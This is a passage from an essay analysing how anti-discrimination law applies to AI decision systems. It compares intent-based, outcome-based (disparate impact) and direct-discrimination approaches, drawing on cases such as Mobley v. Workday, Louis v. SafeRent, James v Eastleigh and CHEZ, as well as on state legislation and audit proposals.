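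Statistics can serve as evidence only if someone collects them. Two plaintiffs in *NFHA v. CFPB*, the consultancy BLDS and the software company SolasAI, earn money by checking lenders' models for discrimination. They allege that lenders have already reduced or ended their demand for this work because of the new rule. Both companies have a financial interest in the old rule, but one would expect this response from a lender that no longer faces federal liability for a disparity and would rather not have a record of it.

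## The case for judging AI decisions by their outcomes

A rule about results would give companies a reason to keep measuring disparities. Disparate impact law in the United States and indirect discrimination law in Europe already require a deployer to justify or change a system that rejects women much more often than men. Supporters of this approach argue that a rejected applicant loses the same job whatever the reason. They think it suits AI especially well because a machine has no motives that could be uncovered, and a statistician can measure a system's results without understanding how it works.

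### The argument from harm

In 2021 the trucking company Stan Koch & Sons paid $500,000 to settle an EEOC suit over a test for drivers. According to Burrows, the company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women it turned away had done the work successfully before. The women lost wages and the company lost capable drivers, whether or not its managers were biased against women.

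In *The Badness of Discrimination* (2006), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is bad, it is bad because it harms people. He rejects the view, which Eidelson later developed, that disrespect can make discrimination bad even if nobody ends up worse off. The harm view is most plausible in cases where contempt does little harm or where great harm is done without contempt. An employer who despises older workers but never receives an application from one does less harm than a well-meaning employer whose software rejects thousands of them.

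This does not mean that every harmful disparity is discrimination. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, discrimination involves treating people worse because they belong to a socially salient group, meaning one whose membership affects how people deal with each other in many settings. Supporters of an outcome rule go further, arguing that if harm explains why it is wrong to turn women away deliberately, a neutral test that turns the same women away for no good reason seems open to the same objection.

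One difficulty for the harm view is that vacancies are limited. If the warehouse company hires ten supervisors either way, a better screening system that lets in one more woman also keeps out someone else, who loses the same wages. Defenders of the harm view therefore have to explain why one pattern of losses is worse than another. They can give more weight to losses to people who are already worse off, or point out that repeated losses do more damage than scattered ones.

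AI makes it more likely that the same person will lose out repeatedly. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 70% chance of rejection at each of 20 employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all 20 reject her is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If they all use the same model with the same cut-off for similar jobs, the chance is 70%. Real employers' decisions are never fully independent, but a widely used system can shut someone out of a whole occupation, which a single prejudiced manager cannot do.

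### What intent and racial classification miss

So many people contribute to an AI system that it is hard to say whose intent should count. The Harvard Law Review's *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025) lists the people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who choose the data and test the system, and the users who apply it. The system's results, by contrast, are "readily observable."

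Banks and colleagues argue that racial classification, the other main concept in constitutional law, does not cover these disparities either, because the Supreme Court defines it narrowly. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor removed Spanish-speaking jurors because he doubted they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The Court treated this as a race-neutral reason, although it could exclude a disproportionate number of Latinos. By the same reasoning, a lender's model that uses shops, banks and census tracts does not classify anyone by race, even if it sorts people much as a racial classification would. Banks and colleagues conclude that disparate impact is the principal legal framework for such cases, though they consider it weak and getting weaker.

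An outcome rule can also apply to deliberate exclusion on a ground the law does not protect. In 2023 the non-profit Open Communities and a renter sued Harbor Group, a property company, over a leasing chatbot that automatically rejected people with government housing vouchers. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, someone had configured the chatbot to do this, but the Fair Housing Act does not forbid discrimination by source of income. The plaintiffs instead based their claim on the policy's racial effect, since voucher holders are disproportionately Black. Harbor Group settled and agreed to stop rejecting voucher holders.

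But disparate impact law covers only the groups that a statute names. Banks and colleagues warn that a model sorting people on thousands of details may create groups that match no legal category, such as people with a certain web browser or apartment number. People rejected for such traits may suffer as much as anyone else, but they are not socially salient groups in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, and their rejection would not count as discrimination under his definition or current law.

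### Whether algorithms suit impact law better than people do

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate impact law works better against algorithms than against the human managers Congress and the courts designed it for, although many scholars think existing civil rights law cannot keep up with algorithms. Kim and Eisler see an algorithm as the kind of identifiable practice that was missing in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), where women tried to sue the retailer as a class of about 1.5 million employees. Thousands of local managers had decided pay and promotions at their own discretion, and the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had not shown a common way of exercising it.

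They attribute this advantage to three properties:

- **Consistency.** An algorithm applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to every file, whereas a manager may judge identical résumés differently when tired or in a bad mood. A disparity in the algorithm's results is therefore easier to trace to a single practice.
- **Replicability.** An expert can run the algorithm again on the same applicants, change an input and compare the results. This also makes it possible to test a proposed alternative, which nobody can do with a manager's "holistic judgment."
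- **Flatness.** An algorithm is a single process with fixed inputs and weights. A manager's decision mixes stated criteria, unconscious bias, office culture and emotion, which are hard to separate.

On this account, a model's opacity is mainly a problem for the deployer. The plaintiff can show a disparity from inputs and outputs alone, and the deployer then has to justify a system its own engineers may be unable to explain.

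The argument is strong for conventional scoring models but needs qualifying for language models. Kim and Eisler call algorithms' outputs deterministic but acknowledge that an AI model can give different answers to the same input. They argue that the pattern across a population stays stable because the answers come from a fixed distribution. For example, even if every résumé had a 50% chance of passing on each run, the pass rate for 10,000 résumés would typically vary by only about half a percentage point (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005).

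Kim and Eisler cite *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Jiafu An and colleagues had several models score about 361,000 made-up résumés. The models gave women higher scores, and Black men lower scores, than white men with otherwise similar résumés. An's team estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. A gap that small would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule, but an experiment of this size can detect it.

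Stability across thousands of people does not help a woman near the cut-off, who might pass on one run and fail on the next. She might be able to show that the system disadvantages women but not that it would have passed her under fair conditions. The results may also depend on who else applied. When David Rozado (2025) asked language models to choose between two candidates, they tended to favour whichever one the prompt listed first. This resembles the order effect that Kim and Eisler describe in human managers.

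Replicating a result requires the same model, instructions and settings. Developers regularly update and retire language models, and lawsuits can take years. If the original version is gone, an expert who tests its successor may find a different disparity. Stored scores and decisions would still show the original disparity, but an expert could not use them to test what would have happened with different inputs. A deployer defending its system, or a court examining it, therefore needs a record of the version and the prompt as well as the results.

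Although a language model repeats one kind of calculation, a hiring process usually includes other steps. One program may extract text from the résumé, the employer writes the instructions, the model gives a rating, and a recruiter decides how far down the list to read. When the model gives an overall rating, the employer has no short list of criteria to defend. Such a model may be easier to test than a manager's holistic judgement, but it is not much easier to explain. The employer might still justify using it by showing that its ratings predict job performance, so the employer would not necessarily lose the case because the model is opaque.

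Kim and Eisler also say their argument should appeal to people who see impact law only as a way to expose hidden intent. This is less convincing, because the more clearly the evidence traces a disparity to a model's training, the less reason there is to suspect that anyone intended it. Good statistics are most useful to someone who already thinks an unjustified disparity is wrong in itself.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

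Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through a hiring platform made by the software company Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

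Workday argued that a software vendor is not an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the traditional job of rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet vendor would not be an agent merely because an employer used the spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date, since the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. The EEOC had filed a brief in April 2024 arguing that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

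Judge Lin supported her ruling with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it do not know this. The employers lack discriminatory intent, so unless the vendor is liable as their agent, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. He had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but that knowledge does not prove intent. She let the disparate impact claims continue because she inferred, from the number and timing of his rejections and his allegations about biased training data, that the tools might be screening people out by race, age or disability. At this stage she had to assume that his factual allegations were true. He will need much better evidence to win, because his hundred rejections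 do not show how other groups fared.

The impact claims could also help revive the intent claims. Judge Lin said Mobley could ask to restore the intent claims if discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, revealed discriminatory intent. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights considers this a general advantage of impact law, since applicants rarely have any other way to find out whether a model used a protected characteristic.

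In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she identified Workday's use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a unified policy. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) quotes her finding that the applicants were "alike in the central way that matters." Kim and Eisler cite this as evidence that an algorithm supplies the common practice missing in *Dukes*. But the standard for provisional certification is low, and Workday now disputes the finding.

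Workday lost several rulings in 2026. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge decided that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law and refused to allow an immediate appeal. In June she let claims under California law go ahead. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that these claims cover applicants who live and sought work outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state. One plaintiff alleges that the tools can infer asthma or a history of cancer from gaps in employment.

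By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. In two filings that month, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to reject proposed classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says the case concerns three features built by two companies on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

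According to Workday, the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from rejection alone. The figures do not show that the features are fair, because most job applications fail at any employer and the figures do not compare older applicants with younger ones. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If the three features turn out to have little in common, Workday's software will have some of the variety that defeated the class in *Dukes*.

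### Cases about housing, insurance and advertising

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher and 16 years of perfect rent payments, lost an apartment because of a score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, she and other plaintiffs alleged that the scoring system did not properly count vouchers. Housing authorities pay about 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At that rate, a tenant with an income of $1,400 a month would owe only $405 of a $1,500 rent, but a system that ignored her voucher would count the full $1,500 against her income.

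Black and Hispanic people make up a disproportionate share of voucher holders, so the alleged error had a racial effect without using race. The judge rejected SafeRent's argument that it only supplied scores and did not make rental decisions. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights reports that the company settled for almost $2.3 million and agreed to have third parties approved by the plaintiffs validate future scoring systems. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the old score was unlawful. The plaintiffs could point to a specific mistake and an obvious correction, which many people rejected by an AI system cannot do.

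In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners in Illinois allege that an insurer's automated fraud screening delays their claims. They did not have the insurer's records, so they relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black respondents more often reported extra paperwork and repeated dealings with the company. The survey was enough for a federal judge to let part of their Fair Housing Act case proceed past a motion to dismiss in 2023, although a survey depends on people's memories and cannot by itself separate the effect of the software from that of the staff.

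In 2022 the US government sued Meta, which owns Facebook, alleging that its algorithms showed housing advertisements for majority-Black areas disproportionately to Black users. The complaint alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, and the settlement addressed outcomes. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* describes how Meta agreed to add a second system that adjusts the audience until it better represents the people eligible to see the advertisement.

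Global Witness, a campaign group, placed job advertisements on Facebook without choosing an audience by sex. Facebook showed some, such as those for mechanics, overwhelmingly to men and others overwhelmingly to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by sex, and in October the French Defender of Rights described the system as indirect discrimination. Neither body can impose a binding order. Global Witness could build these cases because Facebook tells advertisers the sex of their audience, which gave it the group results that job applicants usually lack.

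Meta also faces a lawsuit in the United States, *Does v. Meta*, which twenty-six anonymous plaintiffs filed in July 2026 in the federal district where Mobley is suing. Banks and colleagues list both cases as high-profile challenges to employers' use of AI.

### State laws that keep an effects test

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing impact cases, so state law has become more important. In December 2025 New York amended its Human Rights Law to state expressly that an employment practice can be discriminatory because of its effect alone. The test is whether the practice "actually or predictably results in a disparate impact." The word "predictably" could matter for AI, because a developer may be able to forecast a disparity from tests before the system has rejected anyone.

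Hall, in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, notes that the amendment largely codifies what New York courts already accepted. As Hall describes the defence, the employer must show that the tool is job related and that no less discriminatory practice would serve its need. Under Title VII, the plaintiff must identify a less discriminatory alternative. This difference could matter where only the employer or its vendor has the data to compare two models.

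Illinois makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment in a way that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination." California's employment rules on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply existing liability for adverse impact to these systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools.

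The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued in September 2026 by the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, affirmed that their laws cover practices with "the intent or effect of discrimination." New York, Illinois and California joined the guidance, but New Jersey did not. The document creates no new obligations, but it is useful as a warning that a change in federal policy does not protect a company from state enforcement.

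Massachusetts had already brought such a case against the student lender Earnest Operations. It accused Earnest of failing to test its AI for disparate impact and said the model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest paid $2.5 million in a July 2025 settlement and agreed to test in future. The state relied on its own law as well as the federal credit statute, which the Justice Department no longer reads as covering disparate impact.

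Legislators often use outcome rules when they draft AI laws. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* examined 75 state and federal bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024, of which 44 expressly aimed to reduce AI bias. The most common way to address bias was to regulate outputs, for instance by requiring tests or audits of a system's results.

### Why few applicants can bring a case

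Kim and Eisler think disparate impact law has produced few successful cases against algorithms because plaintiffs lack information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, or which one. Mobley knew that employers used Workday because he had to create an account on its platform, but he could not see which of them had switched on its AI features. In July 2025, more than two years after he sued, the judge ordered Workday to provide a list of those employers.

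Applicants also cannot see how a system treated everyone else. The warehouse applicant knows that she was rejected, but she needs the pass rates for men and women to show a disparity. Sometimes nobody has recorded the data needed to calculate them. In a 2025 discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had no group-membership data for evaluating bias in the models at issue. Workday said in its November filing that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it.

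The figures can be hard to get even after filing a lawsuit. In a further discovery ruling on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The ruling also protects the code and results, according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh. Workday still had to produce the historical data underlying its audits, PYMNTS reports.

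The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday does not control this data because its customers own it under their contracts. The plaintiffs may therefore have to seek records from many employers separately, even though they allege a problem with one vendor's tools.

The privilege ruling has a reasonable purpose, because companies may be more willing to test if they can discuss the results confidentially with their lawyers. But it weakens the claim that an algorithm's results are easy to observe, since an outcome rule gives a company a reason to measure disparities but not necessarily to reveal them. Hall advises employers to consider privileged audits of their AI tools, which would let them find and correct problems while keeping the evidence from applicants.

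### Testers, outcome reports and audits

Kim and Eisler propose giving testers the right to sue over algorithmic systems. Civil rights groups have long used testers, who apply for homes or jobs to check for discrimination. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a landlord who had falsely told her that no apartments were available, even though she did not intend to rent one. With an AI system, testers could submit thousands of fictitious applications. A federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that using fake profiles for such research does not violate the main federal computer crime law.

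*Havens* may not extend as far as Kim and Eisler hope. The Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, and the landlord violated that right by lying to the tester. A person who submits an invented résumé has not lost a job, and Title VII gives no similar right to information. The Supreme Court has also become stricter about what counts as an injury, as Kim and Eisler acknowledge.

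Fictitious applications are also better at finding disparate treatment than disparate impact. In the earlier warehouse example, the model rejected everyone with a two-year employment gap, and such gaps were more common among women. A paired test that changed only the applicant's sex would find nothing, because the model would reject both applications or neither. To detect the disparity, testers would need a set of applications that reproduced the real differences between men's and women's careers.

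Actual results avoid this problem, and Kim and Eisler would require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report their results by protected group. Large US employers already report the race and sex of their workforce to the EEOC, but not the pass rates of their applicants. Mortgage lenders have to publish data on individual applications, including race. Robert Bartlett and colleagues used these records, along with other data, in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022) to estimate that Black and Latino borrowers paid about 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points more interest on home-purchase loans.

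New York City tried a narrower reporting rule for hiring. Employers that use certain automated tools must commission an annual bias audit and publish the results, though Hall notes that they do not have to act on them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered. A reporting rule that gives employers this much discretion will miss many of the systems it is meant to expose.

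Broader reports would need information that some companies do not have. Applicants may decline to state their race or disability, and US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race outside mortgages and a few other cases. Reports would also need to show results for each version of a system separately. If a language model passes women at 60% of the men's rate until June and at the men's rate after an update, the annual average could hide both the earlier disparity and the improvement.

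Finally, Kim and Eisler propose letting regulators demand a system's aggregate results without its source code or trade secrets. They point out that California's privacy rules and the EU's AI Act require some risk assessments in advance, but no regular reports of outcomes by group. An audit right would help regulators compare many employers that use the same product, which no single applicant or employer can do. Companies would also find it harder to claim privilege over figures that a statute required them to produce. But under current federal policy, state agencies are the most likely to use an audit right, and they have fewer staff and can generally demand records only where state law applies.

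## The case for counting a machine's use of a protected ground without human intent

A third approach lies between an intent rule and an outcome rule. Like disparate treatment law, it concerns the ground of a decision, but that ground is identified from how the system works, regardless of what anyone at the company intended. If a hiring model lowers an applicant's score because she is a woman, the employer has discriminated under this approach, even if nobody there intended it or knew about it.

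This approach covers some cases that the other two miss. Suppose training gives the warehouse company's model a weight of −0.8 for having attended a girls' school. An applicant who would have scored 0.55 now scores 0.35, below the cut-off of 0.50. Nobody chose the weight, so an intent rule gives her no claim. An outcome rule may not help her either, because the overall gap between men and women may be too small. If 20 of the 500 women who applied went to girls' schools, and six of them lose an interview because of the weight, the model passes 144 women instead of 150. The pass rate is then 28.8% for women and 30% for men, a ratio of 0.96, and with 1,000 male applicants the gap is only about half a standard error.

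### Direct discrimination without a bad motive

British and EU law on direct discrimination already works this way for rules that people write. In 1985 the council in Eastleigh, England, let people into its swimming pool free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. James, who was 61, had to pay 75p, while his wife, also 61, got in free. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held by three votes to two that the council had directly discriminated against him, because he would have got in free but for his sex. The council's benign motive of helping pensioners was irrelevant. The majority called "pensionable age" a "convenient shorthand expression" for 60 in a woman and 65 in a man, and thought it made no difference whether the council used the shorthand or spelled out the ages.

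The council had adopted a criterion set by others, the pension ages, which already treated the sexes differently. An employer may do much the same when it buys a hiring model.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes such criteria as inherently discriminatory. Pregnancy is another example, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Dekker* (1990), and so is marriage in a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. Direct discrimination can also be subjective, meaning that a protected characteristic influenced the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords accepted that an employer can discriminate directly through a bias its managers do not know they have.

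The best-known EU case on a neutral-looking rule concerned electricity meters. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, where the electricity company had put all the meters on pylons six to seven metres up, too high for customers to read. In other districts it put them at 1.7 metres. The company said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the CJEU said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents, and left that question to the Bulgarian court. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height before that court ruled.

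Two parts of the judgment would help someone challenging an AI system. First, the group harmed by the practice did not have to match the protected group exactly. Some residents were not Roma, and neither was Nikolova, but she could still complain of discrimination on the ground of Roma origin. Second, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity, which would be difficult for a deployer that cannot explain its model.

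However, the CJEU looked at the company's thinking to decide whether ethnicity was the ground for its treatment. The evidence included the company's statements in other cases that Roma people did most of the tampering, which suggested a stereotype. A model trained on records of tampering might pick out the same districts without anyone holding that belief. The court said that a district's record of tampering would be an apparently neutral criterion, so choosing districts on that basis would be a matter for indirect discrimination law. *CHEZ* therefore does not establish that a machine's own pattern of decisions can be direct discrimination.

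### Learned bias as direct discrimination

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that many cases of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. Most European scholars had treated such bias as indirect discrimination.

One argument applies *James* to software. If a model gives a lower score for a girls' school than for a boys' school, the criterion is inherently discriminatory whether a person or a training program selected it. Amazon built such a model. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports that the company discovered in 2015 that its experimental résumé screener was penalising female applicants. The model downgraded résumés containing the word "women's".

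The more ambitious part of the case concerns models that copy biased people. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) restates it as an argument from parity. When a manager's unconscious bias costs a woman a promotion, she has a claim for direct discrimination. If a developer trains a model on that manager's decisions and it learns to prefer traits common among men, the model is doing what the manager did, so the law should treat it the same way. Otherwise an employer could gain a defence by having software imitate its managers. The admissions program at St George's medical school is a clear example of software that copied biased decisions.

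A model is less like a biased manager when it never receives anyone's sex. The manager reacts to the applicant being a woman, whereas the model might give her a lower score for tentative verbs in her cover letter, and would do the same to a man who wrote the same letter. Supporters can reply that the man is also protected under *CHEZ*, since Nikolova could rely on an ethnic ground that was not her own. But this reply works only if sex is the ground for the lower score, and the verbs might instead indicate something relevant to the job.

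To illustrate the problem, Kelly-Lyth describes a model that predicts strong sales from slow speech and active verbs. If these traits make people better at selling, the model is measuring a qualification. If clients prefer to buy from men, and men more often speak this way, the model is close to predicting sex. EU law does not let an employer treat a group worse to satisfy customers. The model's weights could be the same in either case, so a court could not tell which explanation is right by inspecting the model. It would have to find out why people who speak this way sold more.

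The choice between the two labels matters a great deal because an employer usually cannot justify direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU ruled against the use of sex in setting insurance premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. The label also changes what a claimant has to prove. To prove direct discrimination, the applicant from the girls' school would need evidence of how the model treated her school, rather than pass rates for men and women, which rejected applicants can seldom get.

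### Whose ground it is

A model cannot be a defendant, so a court has to attribute its use of a protected ground to someone. Kelly-Lyth thinks that in employment this should be the employer. If a company's paper form required staff to deduct five points from anyone who went to a girls' school, the company would be liable whatever the person adding up the points was thinking. She sees no reason to treat software differently, whether the company built, bought or licensed it. The wording of the EU directives supports this view, because they provide that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" without specifying a wrongdoer. Australian law, however, covers only discrimination by a "person", and some scholars doubt that a fully automated decision meets this requirement.

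The British case *CLFIS (UK) Ltd v Reynolds* (2015) is an obstacle to this view. A manager had ended a 73-year-old doctor's contract after colleagues criticised her work. The Court of Appeal held that if the colleagues were biased but the manager was not, the dismissal itself was not discriminatory. The doctor should have complained about the colleagues' reports, for which the employer would also be responsible. A recruiter who relies in good faith on a biased score resembles that manager, but the software is not a colleague whose report the applicant can complain about. The paper-form analogy avoids this difficulty when the score decides the outcome, but is weaker when a recruiter treats the score as one opinion among several.

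The deployer often makes more choices than it admits. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo, a food-delivery company, had unlawfully discriminated through a ranking system that penalised riders for absences without checking the reason, which could be illness or a strike. The case study *Counterfactual fairness* notes that the system already spared riders who had an accident at work or could not use the platform because of a fault. The court concluded that ignoring other reasons was a deliberate design choice. Deliveroo could not blame a technical limitation, because its system already made exceptions for some absences.

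Holding the developer responsible has different advantages, because the developer selects the training data, can test the model before anyone uses it, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. But a language model's developer may have had no particular job in mind, and the model's use of a protected ground may result from an employer's instruction to look for a "good cultural fit". A developer may also fall outside the relevant statute, so it mattered that a US judge allowed claims to proceed against Workday as the employers' agent. The most workable arrangement is probably for a rejected applicant to sue the employer, which made the decision and which she can identify, and for the employer to recover its losses from the developer by contract.

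A court could also treat the system as if it were an employee. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, even when not at fault themselves, so the court would attribute the system's use of a protected ground to the employer. This would not require giving software rights or legal personality. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate an AI system's legal status from who is responsible for its conduct, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

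The employee analogy could make the employer's liability less strict. Under the UK's Equality Act, an employer can escape liability for an employee's discrimination by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Careful testing might therefore be a defence if the model is like an employee, but the defence does not apply if the model is like a paper form, because the company is then liable for its own criterion. Kelly-Lyth favours the paper-form analogy partly because it avoids the dispute over this defence.

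### Objective standards for AI

American scholars have proposed more general ways to impose liability without proof of intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that liability rules requiring intention might "immunize the use of AI programs from liability". They argue that the law requires proof of a person's actual intent mainly to protect human freedom, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, because a looser rule would make people afraid to speak. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

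Ayres and Balkin propose two substitutes for intention. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose or knowledge, courts could instead require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care. Their examples concern defamation and copyright. If a chatbot invents a list of someone's crimes, they would treat the chatbot as a defectively designed product rather than as a reckless journalist. The firms that trained the base model, adapted it and offered it to the public would each have duties that fit their role.

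The two substitutes would have different effects in discrimination law. Under the presumption, a disparity that a developer could foresee would count as intended. Almost any well-documented disparity might then become intentional discrimination, and the employer would lose the business necessity defence available under impact law. Under the duty of care, an employer that tested its model properly but overlooked the weight it gave to girls' schools would not be liable, and the rejected applicant would have no remedy.

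Direct discrimination law would hold that careful employer liable, but it would not treat a foreseeable disparity as direct discrimination if the model produced it on an unprotected ground. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is therefore a good reason to stop looking for human intent, but it does not show that the test should instead be the ground the machine used. A standard of reasonable care may suit developers better than deployers, since developers control most of the design and testing.

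Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, bases the case on the opacity of complex models. As *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* summarises the argument, the reasons for a model's output can be so hard to discern that the constitutional test of intent breaks down, and courts should instead use negligence or strict liability, depending on the risk. This supports dropping the search for intent, but it also creates a problem for the middle position, because not knowing why a model gave a score means not knowing whether sex was the ground. The middle position therefore needs a way to detect the ground from outside the model, such as a paired test.

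### How much would remain of indirect discrimination

One objection is that almost any biased model could count as directly discriminatory, because training data come from an unequal society and many of the patterns in them have some connection with past prejudice. Mezei and Träger, in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, take the more conventional view that direct discrimination is relatively rare in AI and indirect discrimination much more common.

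Courts have kept the category of inherently discriminatory criteria narrow. British judges require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. The CJEU is somewhat more flexible, but Weerts and colleagues conclude from its cases that a statistical correlation is not enough. The warehouse model's rule on two-year employment gaps would remain indirect discrimination because it also rejects men.

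British courts also do not treat a decision as sex discrimination just because it would not have happened but for someone's sex. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a women-only gym that dismisses an employee for stealing from a bag in the changing room. A man would not have had access to the room, but she was dismissed for stealing, and her sex was only background. The protected ground must have had a significant influence on the decision.

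Learned bias has no such clear limit. Kelly-Lyth accepts that the boundary is hard to draw, but replies that it was always blurred, and that people could hide this because their real reasons were hard to discover. That is true, but an uncertain boundary does more harm when a model's decisions affect thousands of people and direct discrimination has no defence. A sensible limit would be to treat learned bias as direct discrimination only where there is evidence that the labels came from biased human decisions, as they did at St George's. Indirect discrimination law would still cover general inequality in the data.

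Campbell and Smith (2022) propose a much narrower definition in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*. In their view, a person discriminates directly by treating someone adversely and regarding the protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. A formula does not regard anything in the ordinary sense, so a weight that no person noticed would probably fall outside this definition. But *James* is also hard to fit into it, since nothing suggests the council saw being male as a reason to charge someone for a swim.

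### Liability without a justification

Another objection is that this liability is too harsh for predictive tools. Any useful model makes distinctions, and a deployer could be liable for a distinction that it did not choose, could not easily find, and could justify if a court would consider its reasons.

The objection is fairly weak for an identifiable criterion, such as a girls' school or the word "women's", because the deployer can usually remove the criterion and lose little accuracy. Where removing it would greatly reduce accuracy, as in insurance, European law already prohibits basing the prediction on the protected characteristic. The law also makes an exception for genuine occupational requirements.

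The objection is much stronger when a system makes more mistakes about one group. A courier in the UK challenged Uber Eats' facial recognition checks after they repeatedly locked him out, arguing that they made more errors with people from racial minorities. The case settled in 2024, according to Mezei and Träger. Suppose such a check wrongly rejects one in 1,000 white couriers and two in 1,000 Black couriers, and that human checkers would make more mistakes about both groups. Under indirect discrimination law, the company could argue that the check is the best available way to keep customers safe. If the disparity were direct discrimination, the company could not make that argument and would have to abandon the system for a worse one. Kelly-Lyth finds it artificial to deny that people the software fails to recognise suffer on the ground of race, but acknowledges that existing interpretations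 of direct discrimination do not seem to cover them. Indirect discrimination law suits these cases better, because it can require the company to use a more accurate system if one exists.

The effects in An and colleagues' résumé experiment with language models were small. If a résumé passes in 50 of 100 runs with one name and 48 with another, the name has had an effect, but it is unclear whether a court would call this a significant influence on a single rejection.

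### *Bostock* and the American requirement of intent

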